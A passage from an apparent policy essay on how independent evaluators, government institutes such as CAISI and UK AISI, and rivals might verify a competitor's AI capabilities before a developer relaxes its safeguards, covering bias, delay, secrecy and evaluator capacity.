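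CAISI's July findings also became a poor guide to the best Chinese models within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. A developer that had found GLM-5.2 below a threshold should have tested again when GLM-5.3 came out.

### Who should check

The developer that wants lighter duties is well placed to start the case, because it knows its own thresholds and can test an open-weight model as soon as it is released. But it gains from a positive result, and it usually can't get a version of a closed model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. It therefore makes sense for the developer to assemble the case and for someone else to run the decisive tests.

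The rival knows most about its own model. It could quickly confirm which filters its service uses, or notice that an evaluator's server was garbling tool calls. But it has commercial reasons to exaggerate its model's abilities and regulatory reasons to play them down, and it may refuse to answer. Before publishing, evaluators should let the rival correct factual errors, but they shouldn't give it a veto.

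Independent groups such as METR don't sell competing models, and they can disagree with a developer in public, as METR did over Anthropic's staff survey. They can test open-weight models without permission but need the developer's cooperation to test closed ones. A developer gains little by helping an outside group prove that its model is dangerous and badly protected.

Government institutes have a better chance of getting access to several companies' closed models and running the same private tests on all of them. They can also draw on classified information about weapons and attackers. They may be the only realistic choice for comparing two closed models. Their main problem is that they work for governments with interests of their own.

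CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls and promotes American industry. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, not including the newest, V3.2. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", and to credit his department with helping to keep the US ahead. Lutnick's argument doesn't show that CAISI's scores were wrong, but CAISI's staff must have known that their department would welcome one result more than the other.

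The response to Kimi K3 suggests that the pressure can favor either a strong or a weak result for a Chinese model. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, used K3's strong early results to warn that the US could lose the AI race and to argue for light regulation. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was far behind in hacking, a result that could help officials who want to discourage people from using Chinese models.

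The effect of any CAISI bias on a competitor clause also depends on its direction. Developers would keep safeguards they didn't need if CAISI underrated Chinese models to make American ones look better, but they could relax too early if it overrated Chinese models to make a foreign threat look worse. Disputes between American companies are harder still, because a company like Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a body inside the Commerce Department could be neutral about Anthropic's models so soon after the department had restricted them.

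Better reporting would reduce the need to trust the tester. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) noted that the institutes hadn't named the American models in the K3 comparison, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench against 32.2% for K3. Readers can't repeat a comparison with unnamed models, but they can check K3's score, because Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench as a public test and Moonshot released K3's weights four days after the institutes published their results. If CAISI had badly understated K3's score, Moonshot or anyone else with enough computing power could have shown it.

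The UK's involvement also helps, since AISI doesn't answer to the US Commerce Department. But because the assessment was joint, the two institutes could have shared the same mistakes. Two separate assessments would be better, ideally with one from a country that has no leading AI company.

The foreign availability process is also a possible model for dividing the work. In the etching case, SEMI made the claim, BIS investigated it, and a senior official decided. The official also ran BIS, so the separation wasn't complete, but SEMI didn't judge its own claim. Under a competitor clause, the developer could make the claim, an evaluator it hadn't chosen could investigate, and a second evaluator could repeat the work. Where the policy is voluntary, the developer would still make the final decision, but if it had to publish both evaluators' opinions, others could see when it overruled them.

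### Delay, secrecy and limited capacity

A procedure as slow as the one in the etching case would be hard to use for AI. In less than five months, between April and August 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot released or announced four major models. But the testing itself doesn't have to take seven months. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Two evaluators working in parallel could finish in about that time if they already had suitable tests, and perhaps two months would be enough for the whole process.

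A developer that already runs filters would just keep them on for those two months. The wait could do much more harm to a company that is holding back a new model and losing its lead. BIS has a limited remedy for companies in a hurry. A company that has been denied a licence can argue that its buyer could get the product elsewhere, and if it succeeds, the government approves only that sale. A developer could similarly start by unblocking one kind of request for vetted customers. BIS won't let a series of small approvals effectively end a control, and a developer would need the same limit, because many small changes could otherwise do as much damage as one large one.

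Secrecy is a more serious objection. An evaluator can't publish the prompts that got a model to help with a pathogen. Publishing even the conclusion can do harm, because it tells attackers which unguarded model to use. The developer's claim that attackers could easily switch to the rival's model would then become truer, because more of them would know about it.

Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public. A developer could likewise tell the rival and the relevant governments first, then publish after they've had time to respond. Anthropic's June framework would allow developers to leave out material that would endanger public safety, as long as they say what kind of material it was. Under the framework, readers should also be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the risk. A developer that can't meet that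 standard should give the full evidence to both evaluators and publish their opinions. If it can't show the evidence to anyone outside the company, it shouldn't use that evidence to justify weakening its safeguards.

There may also be too few evaluators. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. The EU Code lets a developer go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched properly, found nobody qualified, and allowed for the extra uncertainty. Under a competitor clause, a developer that can't find an evaluator should leave its safeguards as they are.

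Evaluators probably wouldn't have to do this often, since developers don't appear to have used these clauses to weaken safeguards so far. Hacking tests can also be cheap to run once they are built. Twelve runs on AISI's hardest network would cost about $2,000 at the median cost it reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network took five months to build, but AISI can reuse it for other models.

Claims about biology are much harder to verify. Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial was inconclusive about whether AI helped novices, and a larger trial might take so long that the rival would release a better model before the results came in. A developer may therefore have no practical way to show in time that a rival has crossed a biology threshold. It would then have to keep its own filters on, even if the rival's model outscored every expert on the written tests.
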